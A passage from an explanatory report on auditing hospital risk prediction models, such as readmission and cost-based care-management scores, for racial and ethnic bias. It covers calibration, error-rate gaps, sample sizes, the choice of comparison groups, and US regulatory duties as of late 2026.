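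The study reports that calibration was better for White patients, but it may not have tested calibration. It bases this conclusion on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. In every group, the published Brier score equals the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, as it would if the researchers had calculated it from those predictions instead of the probabilities. If so, the finding shows only that the risk scores made more errors for Black patients, which the error rates had already shown.

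Two of the study's statistical tests are also misleading. Wang and colleagues describe the fit of every model as excellent, but their test gave P values below .001, which indicate a poor fit, though with millions of stays even a trivial misfit would produce such values. They also report that LACE's gap in false negative rates in Maryland was not statistically significant. That is hard to believe, because about 115,000 stays by White patients and 80,000 by Black patients there led to a readmission, and with numbers that large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of even 1 percentage point.

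### Differences between hospitals

The gaps in error rates varied widely between hospitals in the same state, especially in Florida, and were generally smaller in hospitals with a higher share of Black patients. In Florida hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black, the gaps for LACE and HOSPITAL reversed direction. A hospital therefore can't assume that a statewide result applies to its own patients.

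Smaller gaps in readmission did not necessarily mean better care. In the Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, Black and White patients had similar readmission rates, and both were above average. Equal base rates make equal error rates possible, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies. An auditor who ranked hospitals by the size of the gap would place some of these hospitals among the best despite their high readmission rates.

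*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), a newer audit of a different tool, also found that the model's performance in each group closely followed the group's base rate, in this case the rate of sepsis. It found no major departure from this pattern by race or ethnicity.

Wang and colleagues compared only Black and White patients. They put everyone else in an "other" group, which accounts for 1.6 million stays in Florida, a state with a large Hispanic population. Their study therefore can't show whether the scores work for Hispanic, Asian, or American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

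### When cost stands in for need

Calibration compares a score with its label, so it can't show that the label is a poor measure of what patients need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a commercial score that health systems and insurers use to choose patients for care management. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

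The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicts a patient's medical costs over the next year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' actual costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

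Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, kidney disease and anemia. Their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher at the same score, a gap the researchers link to a 30% difference in deaths from all causes.

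The HbA1c figure probably overstates the difference in blood sugar. If the 0.4-point gap that Bergenstal and colleagues found at equal glucose applies here, the true difference in blood sugar is equivalent to about 0.2 points of HbA1c, and the mortality estimate is too high. Creatinine, the measure used for kidney disease, has a similar problem. But Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher at the same risk score, a difference that doesn't depend on either blood test.

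The score ranked Black patients too low because less money was spent on their care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The study can't separate the reasons, which may include transport, work schedules, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will reproduce the effects of all these factors.

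To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would be unlikely to reach this widely quoted figure, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which nobody knows in advance, and never moved sick White patients from below the cutoff into the program.

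A more realistic test was to train three new models on the same kind of data with different labels. The table shows who and what was in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
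| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients also accounted for less of the total cost, which matters to an insurer whose main aim is to save money. None of the three models used race as an input.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

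Obermeyer and colleagues also measured who entered the program, which most of the audits described here don't do. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each level of the score, 18.3% would have been Black. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%, so human review at this hospital did little to make up for a poor label.

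### A checklist for problems that error rates miss

A readmission label has a similar weakness to a cost label because it records use of hospital care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) provides 11 questions meant to catch such problems before a hospital starts using a model. The questions cover the label, the design, the training data, earlier validation and how staff will use the result. One is whether some inputs are more likely to be missing in one group than in another.

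Researchers at Johns Hopkins University assessed four hospital readmission models for potential bias. LACE and HOSPITAL had the greatest potential for bias, and HATRIX raised the fewest concerns. The researchers had the most unanswered questions about the readmission model in Johns Hopkins ACG, a commercial system from their own university. The label, meaning the outcome a model is trained to predict, was a potential concern in all four. None of the validation studies they found had compared performance for Black and White patients.

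Some of the same researchers later rated the HOSPITAL score among the least biased in the Maryland and Florida study. Both judgments can be reasonable, because the checklist covers ways a model could cause harm, while the later study measured errors against recorded readmissions. Reviewers can use the checklist to identify a doubtful label that an error-rate comparison would treat as correct, but they can't use it to measure the resulting harm.

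Another item on the checklist is whether people might respond differently to the same score. Wang, Landers and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges sentenced hypothetical defendants. When the judges also saw a risk assessment, the chance of prison fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. If nurses or doctors responded similarly to readmission scores, a well-calibrated model could still lead to unequal help.

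### Two sources of a gap in average error

A model can underestimate risk more for one ethnic group than another even if it gives similar patients similar scores. In a hypothetical example, a model underestimates readmission risk by 5 points for everyone with kidney disease and is correct for everyone else. If 40% of group B and 20% of group A have kidney disease, the average underestimate is 2 points in group B and 1 point in group A. Adding 5 points to the estimates for patients with kidney disease would close the gap. If the model instead gave lower estimates to group B's patients than to equally sick patients in group A, that correction would not be enough.

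The method that Modenesi and colleagues applied to the 130-hospitals dataset can help distinguish these situations. It has four steps:

1. Divide the data so that one part defines the sets of similar patients and another part tests the model.
2. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome without using ethnicity. Two patients count as similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch.
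3. Link each patient to the most similar ones and divide the resulting network into sets, which the researchers call pockets.
4. Assign the test patients to these pockets. In each pocket, calculate the model's average error and the difference in error between ethnic groups.

Patients who differ only in a trait unrelated to the outcome tend to end up in the same pocket. A second set of pockets, based on a simpler linear model, catches errors that vary with a single strong predictor. The method widens its margins of error to account for many comparisons, and it normally tests a gap only if the pocket has at least 100 patients from each group.

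Modenesi and colleagues tried the method on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their original records. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of the number of active chronic conditions. The average prediction, 1.35 conditions, nearly matched the observed average of 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the data. For the four healthier groups, it was 0.19 to 0.72 conditions too high.

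The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients', and both explanations contributed. The high blood pressure subgroup contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Within that subgroup, the score still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

The average error was about 1.2 conditions lower in the high blood pressure pocket than in the others combined. Multiplying that by the 16-point difference between the shares of Black and White patients in that pocket gives about 0.2. By this rough calculation, concentration in a badly predicted pocket accounts for less than a third of the total gap, and most of the rest is between Black and White patients in the same pocket.

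A model trained to predict chronic conditions had no detectable Black-White gap in any subgroup, although a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained. This supports Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that the label was the main problem, but the data are synthetic, so the result isn't independent confirmation from new patients.

In 15 of 17 simulated scenarios with a deliberately added gap between groups, the method located the gap better than the best alternative way of grouping patients. It did worse in one, where the error affected only patients at one extreme of a risk factor. The method also needs many patients in each group. When the researchers audited predictions of death in intensive care, they had 23,216 test stays but couldn't compare Hispanic with White patients, because most of the Hispanic patients came from about four hospitals. Like any comparison with recorded outcomes,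 the method can't detect bias in those outcomes.

### Models that pass their fairness thresholds

Papers on clinical models often report no fairness results. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 prominent papers on predicting cardiovascular disease or COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness measure. An earlier review, *The Need for Ethnoracial Equity in Artificial Intelligence for Diabetes Management* (2021), found that only 10 of 141 papers on AI tools for diabetes reported the ethnic makeup of their patients.

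*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) tests a readmission model for differences between patient groups. The data cover 415,231 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Adisa trained the model on earlier admissions and tested it on 62,285 later ones. Adisa would consider a correction only if a gap exceeded 0.05 in concordance or 10 percentage points in the false negative rate. No ethnic, age, sex or insurance group exceeded either limit.

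| Recorded group | Test admissions | False negative rate | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,364 | 38.6% | 28.5% |
| Black | 11,299 | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| Hispanic | 3,537 | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| Asian | 1,966 | 37.2% | 29.3% |
| Other or unknown | 4,119 | 40.5% | 28.9% |

The model treats these groups very similarly, but it missed about 39% of readmissions overall. It found the other 61% by flagging about 39% of all admissions, roughly 24,000 in the test data, and more than 70% of those flags were wrong. Few hospitals could afford to assign a care manager to that many patients. With a higher cutoff, the model would miss more readmissions, and the gaps between groups could change.

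Adisa doesn't report false positive rates or calibration by ethnic group. Because the false negative rates and the reliability of flags were nearly equal across groups, Chouldechova's formula implies that any difference in readmission rates would produce a difference in false positive rates. If 20% of Black and 17.5% of White patients were readmitted, for instance, the false positive rates would be about 38% and 33%. The model's predicted probabilities were only slightly more accurate overall than predicting the average risk of 18% for every patient, with a Brier score of 0.146 compared with 0.148.

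The database covers one medical center, so the label can't include readmissions to unconnected hospitals. The results don't report separately on American Indian, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander patients.

A model can also pass one fairness test and fail another. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (2026) describes an audit by Lucas and colleagues of four models that predict readmission after bowel cancer surgery, based on 112,077 patients. False positive and false negative rates differed significantly between racial groups in all four models. Yet the models passed the four-fifths rule for Black compared with White patients and failed it only for patients recorded as "Other", who made up less than 6% of the total and may have included people whose race was misrecorded.

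*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) found that admission rates differed markedly between combinations of ethnicity and gender, so the researchers preferred to compare calibration or error rates rather than require equal predicted rates.

An audit with a small sample can miss differences between groups and make a model look fair. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* (2025), a review, describes a study of psychiatric readmission in which Black patients had the highest error rate, but the differences between racial groups were not statistically significant. The lack of statistical significance alone doesn't show that the model worked equally well for every group.

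*Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database* (Raza, 2023) used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, to audit a model that predicts readmission after intensive care. The false negative rate was 12% for White patients, 2% for Black and Hispanic patients, and zero for Asian patients. The figure for Asian patients is unreliable because the test set would have contained only about 60 of them. The paper's text also reports a higher false positive rate for Black patients than for White patients, but its table shows the reverse, with 27% for Black patients and 35% for White patients.

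The published rates in Raza's audit can't all come from the same data. Raza reports that half of the 6,500 records were readmissions and that 87% of the model's flags were correct. But the error rates for White patients and the share of them flagged imply that only about 4% were readmitted, in which case about 9% of flags would be correct. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the audit is weak evidence about any ethnic group.

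Auditors who can't follow patients over time can compare a model's average predictions with national statistics. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) did this for three scores that estimate the risk of developing type 2 diabetes. The study calculated the scores for 9,987 adults without diagnosed diabetes who took part in national surveys between 1999 and 2010, then compared the average predictions for Black and White adults with national surveillance rates. These rates don't depend on one hospital's records, but they count only diagnosed cases. If one group has more undiagnosed diabetes, a score that correctly predicts that group's true risk will seem to overestimate it.

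## Choosing the groups, outcomes and comparisons for an audit

Most published audits compare whichever groups and outcomes their datasets contain, usually Black and White patients and recorded readmissions. A hospital planning its own audit has more groups and outcomes to choose from. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that such choices influence the results and therefore the conclusions people can draw. The hospital can use the evidence on complications and readmission to make many of these choices before anyone tests the model.

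### From the decision to the test

In this example, a health system uses a model to select patients with diabetes for a kidney clinic, where nurses repeat urine tests and adjust the drugs that protect the kidneys. An auditor could work through six steps:

1. Name the decision that the model informs. Here, the score determines who gets a place in the clinic. If doctors also use it to decide whom to refer for a transplant, that is a separate decision with different harms, and it needs its own audit.
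2. List the harms of a miss and of a false alarm. A patient whom the model misses may need dialysis years earlier than necessary. A patient whom it flags needlessly loses a morning to tests and may take someone else's place.
3. Choose the outcome closest to the need that the program serves. For this clinic, that is kidney failure rather than the cost of care.
4. Choose the groups whose risk of that outcome differs from the reference group's in population studies. Add any group whose risk nobody has measured.
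5. Write down the expected direction of each difference, both in the outcome and in the model's errors.
6. Run the test and report every group, including those with too few patients for a useful answer.

The second step also helps to set the cutoff. If the clinic has enough places, staff should flag a patient when the expected harm of leaving that patient out is greater than the expected harm of a needless flag:

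Cutoff = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If staff consider a miss nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff is a risk of 1 in 10. If there are too few places for everyone at or above that risk, capacity sets the cutoff, and the audit should use the cutoff that staff actually apply.

The third step is difficult because the outcome closest to need is often rare. At the 2013 rate for White adults with diabetes, a system with 5,000 patients would have about eight new cases of kidney failure a year. Albuminuria is far more common, but Black Kaiser members had little or no excess of it despite having about twice the White rate of kidney failure. A model could therefore pass an audit on albuminuria and still underestimate their risk of kidney failure. A large, confirmed fall in filtration rate would be a better substitute because it comes later in the disease.

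Readmission reflects use of care as well as illness, so an auditor can measure need more accurately by also counting deaths, emergency visits and observation stays. A model's inputs can also reflect use of care. Wang, Landers and colleagues cite a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, apparently because they mark people who use a lot of health care. Such a model may underestimate the risk of people who rarely see a doctor.

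In the fifth step, the auditor needs to predict errors as well as outcomes. If a model is well calibrated and uses one cutoff for everyone, a group with more kidney failure will usually have a lower false negative rate and a higher false positive rate. If the model instead misses a larger share of that group's cases, the higher base rate is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor should look for a fault. Without a written prediction, the auditor could easily explain either result afterward.

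Naming the main comparisons in advance also limits false positives. Five groups and seven outcomes make 35 comparisons. If no real gaps existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would still be 83%.

### Documented risk by outcome and group

The table compares each group's risk with that of White patients, using data on people with diabetes where available. Most entries come from the Kaiser and VA cohorts, national surveillance and insurance records. "Unclear" means that studies disagree, and "unknown" means that they provide no usable estimate.

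| Outcome | Black | Hispanic | Asian | American Indian and Alaska Native | Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | Higher | Higher | Higher | Similar in 2013, higher before | Probably higher |
| New albuminuria | Unclear | Similar | Higher | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amputation | Higher | Unclear | Lower | Probably higher | Unknown |
| Advanced eye disease | Higher | Higher | Higher | Unknown | Unknown |
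| Heart attack | Lower | Lower | Lower | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hyperglycemic crisis | Probably higher | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Readmission | Higher | Unclear | Similar | Probably higher | Unknown |

Some entries are weaker than others. The higher amputation rate among Black patients appears in national data and among veterans with foot ulcers, but not at Kaiser. The amputation entry for American Indian and Alaska Native patients rests on 42 amputations among veterans with ulcers, and their readmission entry comes from Medicare patients with and without diabetes. For Pacific Islanders, the kidney entry is an inference from a very high per capita rate. The entries for Asian patients are averages that can hide opposite risks, such as the higher rate of coronary disease among South Asian patients.

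Twelve of the 35 entries are unknown, six of them for Pacific Islanders. An unknown entry isn't a good reason to leave a group out of an audit, because nobody has shown that the group's risk is ordinary.

No group has a higher risk of every outcome, so a single list of "high-risk groups" would not suit every model. For example, auditors should expect Black patients to have lower rates of heart attack but higher rates of kidney complications.

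### Why "Black against everyone else" fails for kidney failure

Some auditors compare Black patients with all other patients combined. The comparison group then includes Hispanic and Asian patients, who also have a raised risk of kidney failure.

In this invented example, a clinic's patients are 30% White, 30% Black, 30% Hispanic and 10% Asian, and each group develops kidney failure at its 2013 national rate for adults with diabetes. The model predicts the White rate for White, Hispanic and Asian patients. For Black patients it predicts a higher rate, but one that is still too low.

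| Group | Observed per 100,000 | Predicted per 100,000 | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 159 | 159 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 223 | 159 | 1.40 |
| Asian | 227 | 159 | 1.43 |
| Everyone except Black patients | 196 | 159 | 1.23 |
| Black | 330 | 268 | 1.23 |

An auditor who compared Black patients with everyone else would find a ratio of 1.23 in both groups and report no ethnic gap. But the model is accurate only for White patients, and it is least accurate for Hispanic and Asian patients.

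If the developer corrected the model by multiplying every prediction by 1.23, both ratios would fall to 1, which would hide the problem. The model would then overestimate White patients' risk (ratio 0.81) and still underestimate the risk of Hispanic (1.14) and Asian (1.16) patients.

Comparing White patients with all others combined can also hide disparities. For amputation, the low rate among Asian patients would offset part of the high rate among Black patients. It is better to compare each group separately with the same reference group and to publish every group's figures.

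### How many events a group needs

Separate groups are smaller, and the false negative rate depends only on patients who have the outcome. Its margin of error, for a 95% interval, is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of patients with the outcome)

The full 130-hospitals dataset has about 640 stays by Asian patients. With 10% readmitted, there are about 65 readmissions. If the model misses half of them, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 65), or about 12 percentage points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

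| Stays, with 10% readmitted | Readmissions | Margin for a false negative rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 31 points |
| 200 | 20 | 22 points |
| 640 | 64 | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 points |
| 4,000 | 400 | 5 points |

An audit with 65 readmissions would detect a true gap four times out of five only if the gap were at least about 17 points, even if the White group were so large that its rate was almost exact. An audit of this size would usually miss a gap like the one between Black and White patients under the LACE score in Maryland and Florida, which was 9 to 11 points.

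Calibration uses every stay, but the same 640 stays would still leave a margin of about 23% around an observed-to-expected ratio of 1. These figures assume that each stay is by a different patient, and repeat stays usually make the true margin wider.

All 640 stays must also be test data. If a developer used 70% of them to build the model, about 20 readmissions remain, and the margin grows to 22 points.

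### Pooling, crossing and reporting a group as untested

A hospital with 130 stays by Asian patients a year would need five years to collect about 640. Pooling years makes sense if the model, the cutoff and the records stay the same. Data that span 2021 mix two equations for estimating kidney function, and a software update can change the model. The auditor should check each year's results for a change in direction before combining them.

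Pooling data from several hospitals can produce a gap between ethnic groups that doesn't exist at any one of them. Suppose a model misses 60% of readmissions at one hospital and 40% at another, in every ethnic group. If 80% of the Asian patients who are readmitted come from the first hospital, but only 20% of the White patients do, the pooled false negative rate is 56% for Asian patients and 44% for White patients. Comparing ethnic groups within each hospital and then averaging the differences avoids this problem.

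An audit of all Hispanic patients together could miss a gap among the poorest. In the 2019 study of insured adults, Hispanic patients had excess readmissions at low incomes but not at high ones. But splitting 640 stays into three equal income bands leaves about 21 readmissions in each, with a margin of error of 21 percentage points. It's reasonable to divide ethnic groups by income or hospital only in a few cases that earlier evidence supports, such as Hispanic patients with low incomes.

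Modenesi and colleagues set minimum numbers for any comparison before they look at the outcomes. Each group needs at least 100 stays and, according to the model's own predictions, at least 10 expected events and 10 expected non-events. If the data come from many hospitals, each group must include at least 15 of them, and none may contribute more than 20% of the group's stays. The number of effective hospitals must also be at least 10:

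Effective hospitals = (total stays)² ÷ sum of each hospital's squared stays

If one hospital has 400 of the 640 stays and 24 others have 10 each, the effective number of hospitals is 640² ÷ (400² + 24 × 10²), or only about 2.5. An audit of those patients would mostly reflect the one large hospital.

When a group falls below the minimum, Modenesi and colleagues report it as untested and never merge it with another group to get a result. This is the right approach because merging can hide results for the patients in question. But meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. With only 10 events, the margin of error for a false negative rate is about 31 percentage points.

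For groups that pass, the audit should state how large a gap the data rule out, which is much more informative for a hospital than "no significant difference". In an audit of intensive care patients, Modenesi and colleagues found no Black-White gap in one model's predictions of death. For 97.6% of the Black patients' stays, they also ruled out an average gap of more than 5 percentage points among similar patients.

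The way an auditor divides the data can also leave patients untested. In simulations with the same intensive care records, Modenesi and colleagues planted an error in the predictions for some Black patients. When they tested on hospitals not used to build the model, about 70% of the affected patients were in sets too small to test, compared with 13% when they divided the data by stay. Testing on separate hospitals shows how a model performs at new hospitals. A hospital that audits a model built on its own records needs to divide the data by stay, which shows how the model performs for future patients there.

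### What a gap means and what to do about it

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose health differs, and that more data would not change this. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect disparities.

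The audit results to expect depend on how the groups differ. Suppose one group has more kidney disease, but patients with the same records have the same risk whatever their ethnicity. The best model is then calibrated in every group without using ethnicity, although its error rates will generally differ between groups. Now suppose that risk differs by ethnicity even among patients with the same records, perhaps because the records omit years of untreated high blood sugar. A model without ethnicity will then underestimate risk in one group, however much data its developers have.

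Equal error rates follow automatically in only one of the situations that Pfohl and colleagues consider. In that situation, the outcome is more common in one group, but patients who have it look the same in the records across groups, as do patients who don't. The model must also leave out ethnicity, which makes it miscalibrated within groups.

To help distinguish these situations, Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual one. The auditor weights the whole test population so that its mix of some characteristic matches the group's, then compares the group's error rate with the weighted population's.

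In an invented example, a model misses 30% of readmissions among patients with an earlier admission and 70% among other patients. Patients with an earlier admission make up 40% of all readmitted patients but only 20% of those in group B. The false negative rate is therefore 54% for the whole population and 62% for group B, a gap of 8 points. If the population had the same mix of patients as group B, its rate would also be 62%, so the difference in mix explains the whole gap. If the model instead missed 40% and 80% of readmissions in group B, the group's rate would be 72%, and a gap of 10 points would remain between patients with the same admission history.

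The auditor can also match the groups on the risk score, which tests whether patients with the same score have the same outcomes. If they do, any difference in error rates comes from differences in the share of patients in each group with high or low scores.

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on a large US census survey. When they predicted who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and differences in other recorded characteristics generally didn't explain the gaps in performance. When they predicted who had an income above $50,000, those characteristics explained more of the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity helped less. The same audit can therefore produce different results for two outcomes in the same population.

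A controlled comparison can make a bad model look acceptable. If a model is wrong for everyone with kidney disease, matching patients on kidney disease removes the gap between groups, even though the group with more kidney disease is still affected by more of the errors. Weighting also can't correct for readmissions missing from the records.

The appropriate response depends on the kind of gap:

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
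|---|---|---|
| Error rates differ, but patients with the same score have the same outcomes in each group | Different base rates | Keep the scores, consider a lower cutoff or more places for everyone, and address the causes of the higher rate |
| The model underestimates one group's risk, and also that of similar patients in other groups | Poor predictions for a condition that is more common in that group | Correct the predictions for everyone with the condition |
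| The model underestimates one group's risk compared with similar patients in other groups | Missing inputs or incomplete records | Find the missing information, then retrain or recalibrate |
| Predictions match the label, but one group is sicker at the same score | A label that undercounts the group's needs | Change the label |

Modenesi and colleagues suggest that, while developers work on a repair, staff can also review new patients who resemble a set for whom the model predicted badly. Any repair needs a test on fresh data, because the data that revealed the fault will tend to make the repair look more effective than it is.

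Retraining a model on other hospitals' records to reduce a disparity can make it less accurate for some groups. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive care records from 12 US hospitals to train models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any other site made predictions more accurate overall and for Black and White patients, but less accurate for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing the sites with the most patients from a group did not reliably help that group. Combining extra data with recalibration worked better.

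### Objections to auditing by ethnicity

Ethnic categories can encourage people to explain a difference in risk by biology, as when press reports on the 2002 Kaiser study presented an unexplained difference as genetic. A published table with "higher" in the Black column could have the same effect. But if auditors removed ethnicity, the model's errors would remain and nobody could see which groups they affect. Modenesi and colleagues describe recorded race as a social category and say that a gap shows how errors fall on recorded groups, "not why".

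This reply is less convincing when including ethnicity would make the model itself more accurate. Pfohl and colleagues show that including it can restore calibration within groups, but the old kidney equation shows the problem with building a social category into a clinical result. The improvement is best treated as a sign that other information is missing, such as urine albumin or years since diagnosis. Adding that information would also help distinguish patients within the same ethnic group. If it is unavailable, the hospital has to choose between less accurate predictions for some patients and an input that many people reasonably object to.

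Another objection is that past disparities may not fit present patients, as the fall in kidney failure among American Indians and Alaska Natives shows. Auditors should therefore use population evidence to choose which disparities to check, then use the hospital's own data to test whether they exist there.

A hospital can set aside the national pattern only if its own data are precise enough. Suppose national evidence suggests an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.10 for Black patients, and a hospital finds 0.98. If the interval around the hospital's figure runs from 0.80 to 1.16, its result is consistent with the national one. If the interval runs from 0.94 to 1.02, the hospital has good reason to believe its own figure, once it has checked whether its records miss readmissions to other hospitals.

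The most serious objection to equalizing error rates is that it can harm the group it is meant to help. In the two-level score example, the calibrated score missed 44% of group B's readmissions and 67% of group A's. A hospital could equalize those rates by removing the flag from 160 of group B's patients, 32 of whom would later be readmitted, but group A would not benefit.

This is a strong argument against using equal error rates as a target, but not against measuring them. The same hospital could flag more of group A's patients, if it has the staff, or leave the flags alone, because the score is calibrated in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues add that fairness depends on what an intervention does for patients, so even an accurate model can make disparities worse. For example, if the follow-up calls are only in English, patients who speak little English will get less help from them, even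 if the model flags both groups equally.

### Legal duties as of December 2026

The main federal rule on these models comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In 2024, HHS, the federal health department, issued regulations under it that cover "patient care decision support tools". Health care providers and other covered organizations may not use such tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*.

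The definition covers tools that support clinical decisions, whether or not they are automated. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* gives the example of a triage flowchart. A LACE score would therefore probably count if either a nurse or software calculated it.

Covered organizations must also take steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination, as The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. This duty is narrower than the ban because it requires reasonable efforts and applies only to tools whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic. LACE has no ethnic input, so a hospital has no specific duty to check it for bias, but still may not use it to discriminate. The regulation doesn't prescribe a fairness measure, a sample size or a maximum gap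 between groups.

A federal court has since struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026) concern gender identity and do not include the section on decision support tools. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remain in effect.

A second change affects claims about race more directly. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of aging services. On July 23, 2026, HHS removed liability for effects alone, effective immediately and without a public comment period. It argued that the old provisions encouraged "racial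 balancing". HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination.

HHS is now unlikely to act under Title VI against a hospital whose score unintentionally disadvantages an ethnic group. The effect on Section 1557 is less clear. Its ban on racial discrimination refers to Title VI, so the department may interpret the two alike, but the July announcement did not mention the section on decision support tools. A hospital that finds a large gap and ignores it may create evidence an investigator could use. Some hospitals may see that as a reason not to audit, although auditing and then fixing the gap would be good evidence of reasonable efforts.

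Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the models they buy. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include its intended population, the data behind it, its known risks and its performance. In a letter about plans to drop the requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label.

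The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies this software, announced on October 26, 2026 that it would remove the requirement. When it proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34. Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule will remove the model card requirement.

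According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the change takes effect 60 days after publication, or about December 27, except for some parts that take effect on January 1, 2027. The disclosure requirement is therefore still formally in force in early December 2026. Once it ends, hospitals will have to get the same information through their contracts. An auditor will need at least the label, the years and hospitals the training data came from, any ethnicity inputs, and the number of patients and events in each group the developer tested.
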